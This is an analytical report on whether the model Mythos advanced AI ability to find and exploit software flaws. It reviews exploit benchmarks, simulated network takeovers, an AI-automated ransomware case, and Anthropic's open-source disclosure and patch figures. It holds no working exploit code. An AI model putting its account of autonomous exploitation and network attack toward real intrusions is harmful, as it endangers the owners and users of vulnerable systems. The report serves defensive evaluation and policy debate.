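Schneier's emphasis has shifted the most. In May he thought finding and exploiting flaws seemed easier than finding and fixing them. In September, when Microsoft was about to fix a record 972 or so flaws in one monthly update, he called this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. In the same post on Schneier on Security, he agreed with Microsoft that patches now had to be installed "immediately", because models can work out an exploit from the patch itself. He predicted that the number of flaws found would keep rising, then fall as the models ran out of them.

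Kaiser sounded more alarmed at Infosecurity Europe than she had to Reuters. She said that posts about AI on criminal forums had risen from 38 in December 2025 to nearly 1,500 in February 2026. But that rise came before Anthropic announced Mythos, and much of her talk was about cloned voices and fake identities. She could believe everything she said there and still think that most attacks did not depend on AI.

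Expel updated its article on Hutchins's views in October and kept his main conclusion, that AI lets more people carry out attacks but does not give the best attackers new powers. The article also still said that current models cannot carry out an entire attack without human direction and human-built tools. In July, Axios had reported that one hacker used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, including writing the exploit code and negotiating with the victim. The hacker was still in charge, but had handed over much more of the work than Hutchins's spring tests would have suggested.

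### Where the two camps part

Both camps accept that models could find flaws before Mythos, so they disagree mainly about whether its exploits are new and who can produce them. After a week with the model, Greg Anderson wrote in *You're Being Misled About Mythos* in October that it was "largely as advertised". He runs a company that sells software for managing flaws, and he thought those raising the alarm ignored the people who had been doing the same work as Mythos for decades, some of whom had grown rich by selling flaws to governments. Anthropic sees this as the reason to worry, because an ability that used to belong to a few experts could soon belong to almost anyone.

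They also agree that repair is slow, but disagree about whom that hinders. False alarms waste an attacker's time too, and Schneier argued in April that if a model produced thousands of them, skilled people would still have to sort through the results. But a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. The attacker can then stop, while the defender still has to do the whole repair.

Few of the sceptics expected limits on access to last. Lindner predicted in April that China would have an equivalent model in five or six months and that an open-source version would follow within a year or two. Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months was similar. The disagreement is over how much wider access would matter. Lindner thought criminals could keep impersonating a victim's boss or IT department with the tools they already had. But Zach Lewis, who runs technology and security at a pharmacy university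 in St. Louis, told the same reporter that people with little coding experience could now send an agent to do the work for them.

Whether attacks rise depends partly on what one counts. Better phishing could increase the total number of attacks, but that would not vindicate the fears about Mythos. The total could also stay flat while exploits replaced stolen passwords as the usual way in, which would count against Hutchins's view. The most useful figures are the share of break-ins that begin with an exploit, the time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes, and the damage that follows.

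## Was Mythos much better than earlier models?

The unnamed researcher in the Reuters article said that long before Mythos, AI was finding more bugs than people could deal with. Whether that makes Mythos ordinary depends on what you want a model to do with a flaw, as the clinics' booking program shows.

A reviewer who is given only the 20 lines of code that open an appointment, and asked whether anything is wrong with them, will probably notice the missing check. If she is given the whole program, she has to read many thousands of lines, nearly all of them sound, without knowing whether there is anything to find. Building an exploit is a separate task. For the booking program, a short script is enough, but in a modern browser an attacker has to get past several layers of defence that engineers added to make flaws useless.

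People on both sides have used evidence about one of these tasks to settle arguments about another.

### Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code

Many sceptics, including Schneier, relied on a test by AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and patching flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, started from one of Anthropic's showcase examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an outsider take complete control of a machine sharing files over a network. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function containing the flaw, explained what it did and which of its inputs came from the network, and asked them to assess its security. All eight spotted the flaw. One of them cost 11 cents per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview.

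The models did much worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. One identified the whole flaw, another identified most of it, and a third classified the code as robust, although it had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly. Fort called this pattern "jagged", meaning that a model's size and price were poor predictors of its performance on a particular task.

After Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the patched version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18, and only one model was right about both versions every time.

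False alarms matter much more when nobody has picked out the code in advance. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions contains a serious flaw. A model that wrongly flags two-thirds of the sound functions would raise nearly 6,700 false alarms for one real finding. That rate is too pessimistic for most code, which looks less like flawed code than a repaired function does. But even at a rate of 1%, somebody would have to check about 100 false alarms to find the flaw.

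A model shown the right function can also infer that there is probably something to find, since people rarely ask about a function for no reason. Some of Fort's prompts contained further hints, such as to consider numbers wrapping round, which is how the OpenBSD flaw arises. A commenter under *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of searching a haystack.

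Fort acknowledged most of this and described his results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. But he argued that a good harness narrows the search by dividing a codebase into pieces and choosing which ones a model should examine. Anthropic's harness ranked files in a similar way, so Mythos also had some help with its search.

### Finding the flaw in a whole file

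In May, two researchers at University College London made the task harder. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) used six flaws that Anthropic had publicly credited to Mythos or that the researchers could link to it with high confidence. They gave each model the file that contained the flaw (two files for FreeBSD), but did not name the function, show the patch or describe the mistake. The files ranged from about 500 to 4,500 lines. Three models made three attempts at each flaw, 54 in all, and the researchers judged by hand whether a model had found the right flaw.

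GPT-5.5 found the target flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 of 18, and the open-weight model Kimi K2 in none. No model found the OpenBSD flaw, which lies in a 179-line routine in a 4,461-line file.

Kimi K2 did worse when it was given more code to search. In AISLE's test, it flagged the isolated FreeBSD function on every run. When David and Gervais gave it the two complete files, nearly 3,000 lines, it missed the flaw in all three runs and reported other problems nearby instead. The prompts differed and the model versions may have too, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results fit the expectation that a flaw is easier to find in an isolated function.

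The three models submitted 53 suspected flaws between them, most of which did not match the target. In one case, GPT-5.5 found a different flaw on the list while looking for another in the same file, and some of the other mismatches may also have been real flaws. David and Gervais did not run the models on repaired files, so their experiment does not measure how often the models would report flaws in sound code.

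The paper has bigger problems as evidence that Mythos was special. David and Gervais did not test Mythos, and the model they called Opus 4.7 has an identifier dated May 2025, almost a year before Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Its poor result therefore probably belongs to a much older model.

They also gave each model only 15 minutes to search and 15 more to check a finding. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw in a campaign of about a thousand runs. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt, it will miss it in three attempts 97% of the time but will almost certainly find it in a thousand. A model that failed three times could therefore still find the flaw in a much longer search. David and Gervais said that their results did not refute Anthropic's claims. They objected that the public evidence did not separate the model's ability from the size and design of the search.

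### Did AISLE answer the objection?

AISLE then tested whether cheap models could search for bugs without a person choosing the code. Its *System Over Model* presented nano-analyzer, a tool that runs small models across an entire codebase. The company said the tool detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, with a model as small as the smallest in Fort's original experiment. The tool also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

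In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, an outsider, had more trouble when running the tool on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that work on local hardware. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run led clearbluejar to qualify that result.

This answers much of the objection. The new bugs are better evidence than the old one because AISLE could not have known about them in advance and the people who confirmed them had no reason to flatter the company. AISLE's earlier record is even stronger evidence. Fort reported that since mid-2025 its system had found more than 180 flaws that received CVEs, across more than 30 projects. These included all 12 flaws fixed in a single security release of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE has a commercial interest in the idea that a good harness matters more than an expensive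 model, but CVEs and accepted patches are public. The unnamed researcher was right that AI had been finding serious bugs for months.

AISLE's work leaves two gaps. The FreeBSD flaw was the easiest of Anthropic's examples for other models to recognise, so success with it doesn't show that small models would have found the subtler ones. AISLE also did not test whether the models could build working exploits. Fort asked several of them how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible answers, but nobody ran any code. None proposed the method Mythos had used to overcome the main practical obstacle, though some proposed others that might have worked. Fort suggested that this kind of engineering was what set Mythos apart, but he thought it mattered less for defenders, who mostly need to find, rank and patch flaws.

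### What Mozilla found in Firefox

The best-known result from a complete product came from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox is a large, heavily tested program, and Mozilla's own developers decided what needed fixing, so this test was much closer to real work than asking a model about one function.

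Mozilla's results would show that Mythos was ten times better at finding flaws only if Mozilla had searched equally hard both times. If it had examined far more of the code in the second search, or made far more attempts, it would have found more flaws even with the older model. Epoch AI raised the same doubt about the sharp rise in flaws reported by Anthropic's partners as a group, because Anthropic's usage credits had given them more to spend on searching.

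Epoch AI also reported that Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, but said it had not found entirely new classes of flaw. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, whose maintainers had already used several other AI tools on the code. Anthropic conceded in May that many generally available models could find large numbers of flaws, even if they missed the most sophisticated ones.

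Epoch AI concluded that Mythos raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better than earlier models, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by building an exploit. This could matter more than a longer list of suspected flaws to a company with limited staff to check reports. Because building exploits helps a model check its findings, evidence about its ability to exploit flaws also has some bearing on its ability to find them.

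### Turning Firefox flaws into exploits

The critics' most effective point came from flyingpenguin and concerned the Firefox exploit test. Mythos's success rate in that test fell from 72.4% to 4.4% without the two easiest flaws. Anthropic also recorded partial control of the program in 29 attempts that fell short of a full exploit.

The critics were right that 72.4% is not the chance that Mythos could exploit a typical Firefox flaw. If each of the 50 kinds of crash had a different cause, the two easy flaws would account for only ten of the 250 attempts. So either many of the crashes shared a cause, or Mythos kept switching from the crash it was given to a flaw it could exploit. A real attacker would also switch to a flaw they could exploit, but 4.4% is a better guide to how often Mythos would exploit a flaw somebody else had chosen.

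The lower figure still leaves a large gap between Mythos and its predecessor. Opus 4.6 succeeded in at most 1% of its attempts with the two easy flaws available, and Mythos succeeded several times as often without them. The criticism shows that Anthropic's most striking number was easy to misread, but it doesn't disprove the improvement.

Anthropic later tested Mythos on newly disclosed flaws in Firefox. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the model could now produce working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Because these flaws were already public (N-days), the result is evidence about how long users can safely wait to install a patch, not about whether Mythos could have found the flaws itself.

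### ExploitBench

Anthropic designed and ran the Firefox test itself. Two groups of academics published broader tests in May that included other companies' models.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Developers had already patched these flaws, and each model received the vulnerable version of V8, the patch and a short description of the flaw. It then had 300 turns to build an exploit, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. V8's usual defences were on. Lee and Brumley split the work into 16 milestones, from running the faulty line of code to running code of the attacker's choice, and checked each one automatically so that a model couldn't pass by claiming success.

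In the main version of the test, each model made three attempts at each flaw. Mythos reached the final milestone on 18 of the 41 flaws, and none of the eight publicly available models reached it on any. GPT-5.5 reached it on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own harness. The public models usually reached the faulty code and often made the program crash. They then got stuck, often with plenty of turns left, so a larger budget alone might not have helped.

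Lee and Brumley put the average cost of Mythos at $204 per attempt, against $51 for GPT-5.5. Including failed attempts, Mythos cost about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. For comparison, Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later ran the test with its own version of the software. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's newest public model, released seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos.

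These scores measure the share of all milestones a model reached, not the share of flaws it exploited. A model that reached the first eight milestones on every flaw would score 50 without producing a complete exploit. Since most models can reach the faulty code, the scores understate the differences that matter to an attacker, who needs the last milestone. CAISI's results are still important because it did its own testing and ranked the models in much the same order as the original test. In that test, Anthropic had run the Claude models itself and passed the transcripts to Lee and Brumley for checking.

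### ExploitGym

The second group used many more flaws and a wider range of software. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) assembled 898 patched flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, they gave the model an input known to trigger it and two hours to turn that input into an exploit. To succeed, the model had to retrieve a secret accessible only by running code without permission. A second model then checked that the first had used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

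Mythos exploited 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). Other models were far behind, with 54 for GPT-5.4 and 15 for Opus 4.6. Mythos exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, but only about 30% more than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was ahead on Linux, with 22 exploits to Mythos's 12.

Even a perfect attacker might not score 100%, because the researchers did not limit the collection to flaws known to be exploitable in this way. They told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of them were. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos's 17% success rate means that it exploited about 27% of the flaws that anyone could have exploited.

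Other features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The main results come from runs with standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues found that switching them on reduced success substantially, though not to zero. The companies had also disabled the safeguards that would normally stop the models from helping with such work.

The time limit may have hurt Mythos's results. Mythos spent an average of 102 of the 120 minutes allowed on each flaw, while GPT-5.5 spent 70. Lee and Brumley had limited the number of turns instead of the time, partly because a company's slow servers can make a capable model look worse. The time limit could explain some of the difference between the two tests. Another likely reason is that Lee and Brumley kept V8's defences on, and Mythos was much better than its rivals at getting past them.

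### Attacking a whole network

An exploit gets an attacker into one program or machine. To lock up a company's files, a ransomware gang also has to explore the network, collect passwords and move between computers without making too many mistakes.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve hidden text. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

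But in a later comparison on its advanced exercises, GPT-5.5 was just as good. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported expert scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. CAISI also found GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on 285 difficult exercises of its own, with 70.5% to Mythos's 65.6%.

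AISI's larger test was a simulated company network that a model had to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and finished 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit. It failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site, where it got stuck in the office systems before reaching the industrial equipment.

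AISI then received a newer version of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial site in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos.

These simulated networks were easier to attack than most real companies' networks in important ways. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, it lacked some common security tools, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This is somewhat reassuring for a large bank, but a small clinic with no security staff looks more like AISI's simulation.

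### How GPT-5.5 compared

People who said that Mythos was nothing special often pointed to GPT-5.5. The results for the two models look like this:

| Test | What the score counts | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Another Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder's report of AISI's expert exercises | Exercises solved | 68.6% | 71.4% | 48.6% (Opus 4.7) |
| CAISI's exercises | Exercises solved | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% (Opus 4.8) |
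| AISI's company network | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 6 | 3 | 0 (Opus 4.6) |
| Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym | Flaws exploited out of 898 | 157 | 120 | 15 (Opus 4.6) |
| CAISI's run of ExploitBench | Milestones reached | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% (Opus 4.8) |
| Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench | Flaws fully exploited out of 41 | 18 | 0 | 0 (Opus 4.7) |

Mythos and GPT-5.5 did equally well on short, self-contained exercises, but Mythos was ahead on longer attacks and on exploits against well-defended software. According to Epoch AI, people had thought the models equal because some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and because some tests were too easy to separate the best models. For example, Mythos solved all six of AISI's longest exercises every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

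That explanation doesn't account for all the results. Both models failed about three in ten of the expert exercises, so those weren't too easy. On some kinds of hacking, GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos.

### Which sceptical claim survives

The unnamed researcher's claim holds up as stated. Before Mythos, other models could already find many serious flaws in important software, at least when people had built a good harness for them. AISLE's 2025 record is better evidence of this than its more famous test of the FreeBSD function.

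It is harder to say whether Mythos was any better than those models at finding flaws. Schneier went further than the evidence in June when he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better. Epoch AI knew of no public test hard enough to compare the best models at finding flaws in source code. In November, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) went too far in the other direction by claiming that independent evaluations showed a wide gap in both finding and exploiting flaws. It cited AISI's simulations and exercises, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, none of which had a model search a large real codebase for unknown flaws. Cloudflare's trial of several models in one harness came closest to a fair comparison, but Cloudflare published no rates that would show how far the others were behind Mythos.

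The broader claim that comparable abilities of every kind already existed is wrong about exploits. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model two months before Mythos, could barely produce them. GPT-5.5 came much closer, but it was released around the same time as Mythos, so its performance isn't evidence of what attackers could do before April. Skilled people could write such exploits long before any model could, as Hutchins and Anderson pointed out, but now a model could do much of this work for about $1,400 a flaw.

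GPT-5.5 does show that Anthropic's lead was short. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and estimated that Mythos was 7 months ahead of the previous trend (plausibly 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. By July, even the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had roughly reached the level of Opus 4.6, according to CAISI. Restricting Mythos could therefore give defenders a head start of months, and the value of that head start depended on how many flaws they could fix in that time.

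## Is checking and fixing flaws the bottleneck?

Open-source software offers the clearest view of how defenders used their head start, because Anthropic has published running totals of its findings there since 22 May. Reuters' unnamed researcher and Anthropic both said that month that repair was the bottleneck, and repair does lag far behind discovery. But repair involves several kinds of work by different people, and where a delay occurs can determine whether it is almost harmless or helps attackers.

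### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

By 22 May Anthropic had run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws, or candidates, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic's staff, then began checking the severe ones by reproducing each problem and judging its severity afresh. Anthropic gave these totals:

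| Stage | Flaws | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% |
| Real | 1,587 | 91% |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 | 48%, but see below |
| Patched | 75 | 14% |

About 175 of the 530 reports were sent unchecked, at the request of some maintainers, so only the model had rated the severity of those flaws. The other 355 or so covered checked flaws, roughly a third of the 1,094 that the checkers had confirmed. Another 827 confirmed severe flaws were waiting to be reported.

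The 75 patches give a fix rate of 14%, 1.2% or 0.3%, depending on the denominator. Maintainers had patched 14% of the severe flaws reported to them, which is the fairest measure of their work. The 1.2% is the share of all candidates the model rated severe, including more than 5,600 that no maintainer had heard about. The 0.3% means very little because it compares patches for severe flaws with candidates of every severity.

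*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list the next day, gives the company's figures for flaws of all severities. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. It had sent more than two-thirds of the reports unchecked.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were recent, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. Recent reports alone can make the share of patched flaws much lower. If Anthropic sent one report a day for 70 days and maintainers patched every flaw exactly 60 days after hearing of it, only the ten oldest reports would have led to patches by the 70th day. That is also 14%, even though maintainers would eventually patch every flaw.

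Anthropic also said that a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had patches, which would leave out the slowest ones.

### The count by November

Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher who has followed the project since its launch, reviewed Anthropic's ledger in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The ledger is a public list of hashes for the findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of 26,153 candidates, 2,736 were on the ledger, and Anthropic had marked 202 of those as fixed, which is 7% of the ledger and 0.8% of all candidates.

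But Anthropic's dashboard, the page with its running totals, gave 421 patched flaws at the time. The two counts have never agreed:

| | May | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly. Timing may explain part of the gap. Anthropic doesn't reveal which project a flaw is in until the disclosure window closes, often weeks after the patch, and it may leave the flaw's status unchanged until then. Anthropic has not explained the gap.

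The number of fixes depends heavily on which count is used. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results damning because Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The number of patches on the dashboard rose by 208 over about the same period. KIberblick's *Glasswing: 38.000 Funde, wie viele zählen?* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of numbers, found that VulnCheck had copied the figures correctly but had used the less favourable count.

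VulnCheck also misread the duplicates, which rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Garrity took them as proof that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held them back. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates are still embarrassing for Anthropic, because it had already sent many of them to maintainers, who had to read about the same bug twice.

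The later counts also show that Anthropic's explanation, that it was too early to expect more patches, accounts for only part of the shortfall. By September, maintainers had known about all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May for more than 90 days. Even if all 421 patches had been for those flaws, about three-quarters of the flaws would still have had no known patch. Some were probably false alarms or duplicates, and Anthropic may have missed some patches.

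Maintainers have nevertheless been catching up. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, about three times as many as in May. The number of patches had risen more than sixfold, so the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%.

A much larger backlog had built up before flaws were reported to maintainers. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates (17%) and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers through this route. Some of the remaining 4,147 must be duplicates or flaws already reported by others. But Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them, and that human review is the step that limits its pace. In June, Garrity noticed that ten undisclosed findings were already past Anthropic's own 90-day limit.

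So far, the tightest constraint in this project has been checking and reporting the flaws. In June, Schneier on Security called it "weird" that almost none of them had patches. The November figures suggest that most maintainers could not patch the flaws because they did not know about them. Even so, a company asking for trust should be able to reconcile the ledger with its own totals.

### What checking involved for curl

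In May, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received a report from a Mythos scan that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. It took hours of work to establish that three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity.

Garrity lists several questions a checker has to answer besides whether the code misbehaves, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, whether somebody has already reported the flaw, and whether it falls outside what the project promises to protect. For example, a program may crash when its owner types a strange command, but an attacker gains nothing from that bug if only the owner can type commands. The maintainers usually know such things best, so outside checkers can't do all of this work for them.

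Figures from later in the year were no better. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Stenberg said on 6 November that he had received 45 more reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered by his published results, 19 described no vulnerability, six described low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine still awaited a decision. About one in four of the 25 reports with a decision therefore described a real vulnerability.

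That does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim that 94% of reviewed findings are real, because the two rates measure different things. Anthropic's rate covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed, and it counts bugs as real even if somebody had already reported them or the maintainer does not intend to fix them. It is therefore a poor guide to how many reports a maintainer will find useful. Curl is also an unusually hard case because its maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools. When fewer flaws remain in a program, a larger share of new reports will be false alarms.

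Claude's severity ratings add to the work. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These findings may not be typical, because maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory. But if nine out of ten reports are rated high or critical, a volunteer can't use the rating to decide which one to open first.

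On 8 October, Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source projects can choose to use, checking the results themselves. By then Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, reviewed about 6,000 and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This relieves Anthropic's bottleneck mainly by shifting the checking to maintainers. Later that month, according to KIberblick, curl began accepting reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, citing an "avalanche" of reports. Handling them in public saves time, but it also lets attackers read about small flaws before they are fixed. The banks that tested Mythos had found it was good at combining such flaws.

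The cost of checking could fall quickly, though. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cited a Microsoft test on Linux in which an AI tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw. KIberblick, a site that runs its own small AI search, attaches a reproducible demonstration to every report and says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. The sample is small and the figures are the site's own, but they suggest that maintainers respond much better to flaws that somebody has already checked.

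### The 129,000 flaws at Glasswing partners

Anthropic published a far larger number on 6 October, when it announced the new tiers of access in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more between April and October. People had so far rated more than 33,000 of all these flaws high or critical.

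The 129,000 and the 37,966 come from different software. Partners mostly searched their own products and systems, and outsiders can't see what they found or quietly repaired. The ledger covers only the flaws that Anthropic found in open-source projects. The partners also said they had verified their findings, whereas most of the 37,966 are still only suspected flaws. A better comparison for the 129,000 is therefore the 5,500, which is reasonably consistent with the 6,009 findings that the outside firms had confirmed by November.

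The larger number is uncertain. It comes from a survey with only 33 responses, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) noted that the organisations had sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher because most partners are missing from the survey. But partners with a lot to report may have been more willing to answer, in which case scaling up from their responses would overestimate the total.

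The survey provides even less information about repair. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reported more than 9,300 patches released so far. Dividing that by 134,500 flaws gives 7%, but this isn't a fix rate, because fewer than half of the partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) also points out that the survey and the ledger aren't directly comparable. We can conclude only that partners had patched at least several thousand flaws, many more than the 629 patched in open-source projects.

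Organisations can fix flaws more easily in code they own. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, customers patched over 2,100 flaws with an ordinary public model. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slow process of private disclosure.

### Makers are patching faster than users install

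Large software makers now patch flaws much faster. By 22 May, the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times its usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected its monthly updates to keep growing for some time, and they did. The September update that Schneier discussed fixed a record 972 or so flaws. These companies, at least, can keep producing patches as the number of findings rises sharply. The increase is not all due to Mythos. By November, VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic only 442 of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026, although partners may not have credited the company for flaws they found in their own products.

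Each of those patches then becomes a job for everyone who uses the software. Users were falling behind before Mythos existed, as Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, shows with figures from the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches. They concern flaws in the KEV catalogue, which attackers are known to use and which ought to come first:

| KEV flaws | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
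| Fully remediated | 38% | 26% |
| Not remediated at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to full remediation | 32 days | 43 days |

Security teams were working no less hard than before. The security firm Qualys, which contributed to the report, found that the median time to close a detected KEV flaw stayed at nine days. But that median covers only the flaws that teams closed, and the workload had grown by 78%, from 296 million instances to 527 million. If Verizon's percentages applied to those instances, which is uncertain because the two may count differently, organisations would have fixed about 112 million in 2024 and 137 million in 2025. That is a 22% increase, but the number left unfixed would still have grown.

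### Coverage and residue

Sistany, an independent researcher in Ottawa, wants companies to measure this problem before they release software. Remediation coverage is the number of flaws fixed divided by the number identified. The residue is the number of identified flaws left unfixed, which he describes as those the organisation "has decided to ship with". He counts a flaw as identified only after somebody has confirmed it and removed duplicates, and he does not count a workaround as a fix.

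Anthropic's May figures for severe flaws allow a rough calculation, although Sistany had a single product in mind and would have left out the unchecked reports. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws and confirmed another 827. Of these 1,357 known flaws, 75 had been patched, so coverage (the share patched) was 5.5% and the residue (the number still unpatched) was 1,282.

Low coverage can be a sign of progress. Suppose the company that makes the clinics' booking program used to find 40 flaws a year and fix 30, for a coverage of 75%. It then buys access to a better model, finds 200 and fixes 100. Coverage has fallen to 50% and the residue has grown from 10 to 100, but the program is safer because the company has removed more than three times as many flaws. Most of the 100 unfixed flaws were there before, but nobody knew about them. Sistany recognises that a company could improve its coverage by searching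 less, so he wants it to publish the scope of its search alongside its coverage. Percentages of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates call for the same caution, because they fall whenever the company searches more code.

Companies tend to do the cheap repairs first, and Sistany argues that the expensive ones left over often involve basic design mistakes that are especially valuable to an attacker. He concedes that some flaws are both cheap to fix and valuable to an attacker, such as a mistake in code that reads files from strangers. A list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing, because it saves the thief from having to search for them. Anthropic and the firms it works with now hold thousands of such entries.

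The US government has accepted that some flaws will inevitably go unfixed for a time. In June, CISA told federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and allowed them to leave the least dangerous until the next major system upgrade. Sistany thinks this is right while staff are scarce. But he worries that CISA ranks flaws partly by how likely outsiders are to find and use them, and that old estimates of this likelihood are unreliable now that flaws are easier to find.

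### What automated patching can shorten

Models can both find flaws and write patches. Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview to draft patches and run checks before releases in June, according to SecurityBrief. Sistany cites research systems that produce a "plausible" patch for more than 80% of the flaws in standard benchmarks. A plausible patch stops the original attack and passes the program's existing tests, but it may still break something those tests don't cover. The benchmark flaws are also easier to repair because somebody has already located and described them.

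Writing the patch is also only part of the job. Somebody has to work out what else the change affects, adapt it to older versions that customers still run, schedule a release and persuade customers to install it. Sistany argues that faster code-writing cannot remove these delays. He admits that he knows of no published breakdown of the costs, and that his argument fails if writing patches is the main expense. Models may help with some other steps too, and he names predicting side effects and adapting patches to old versions as promising areas that get little attention.

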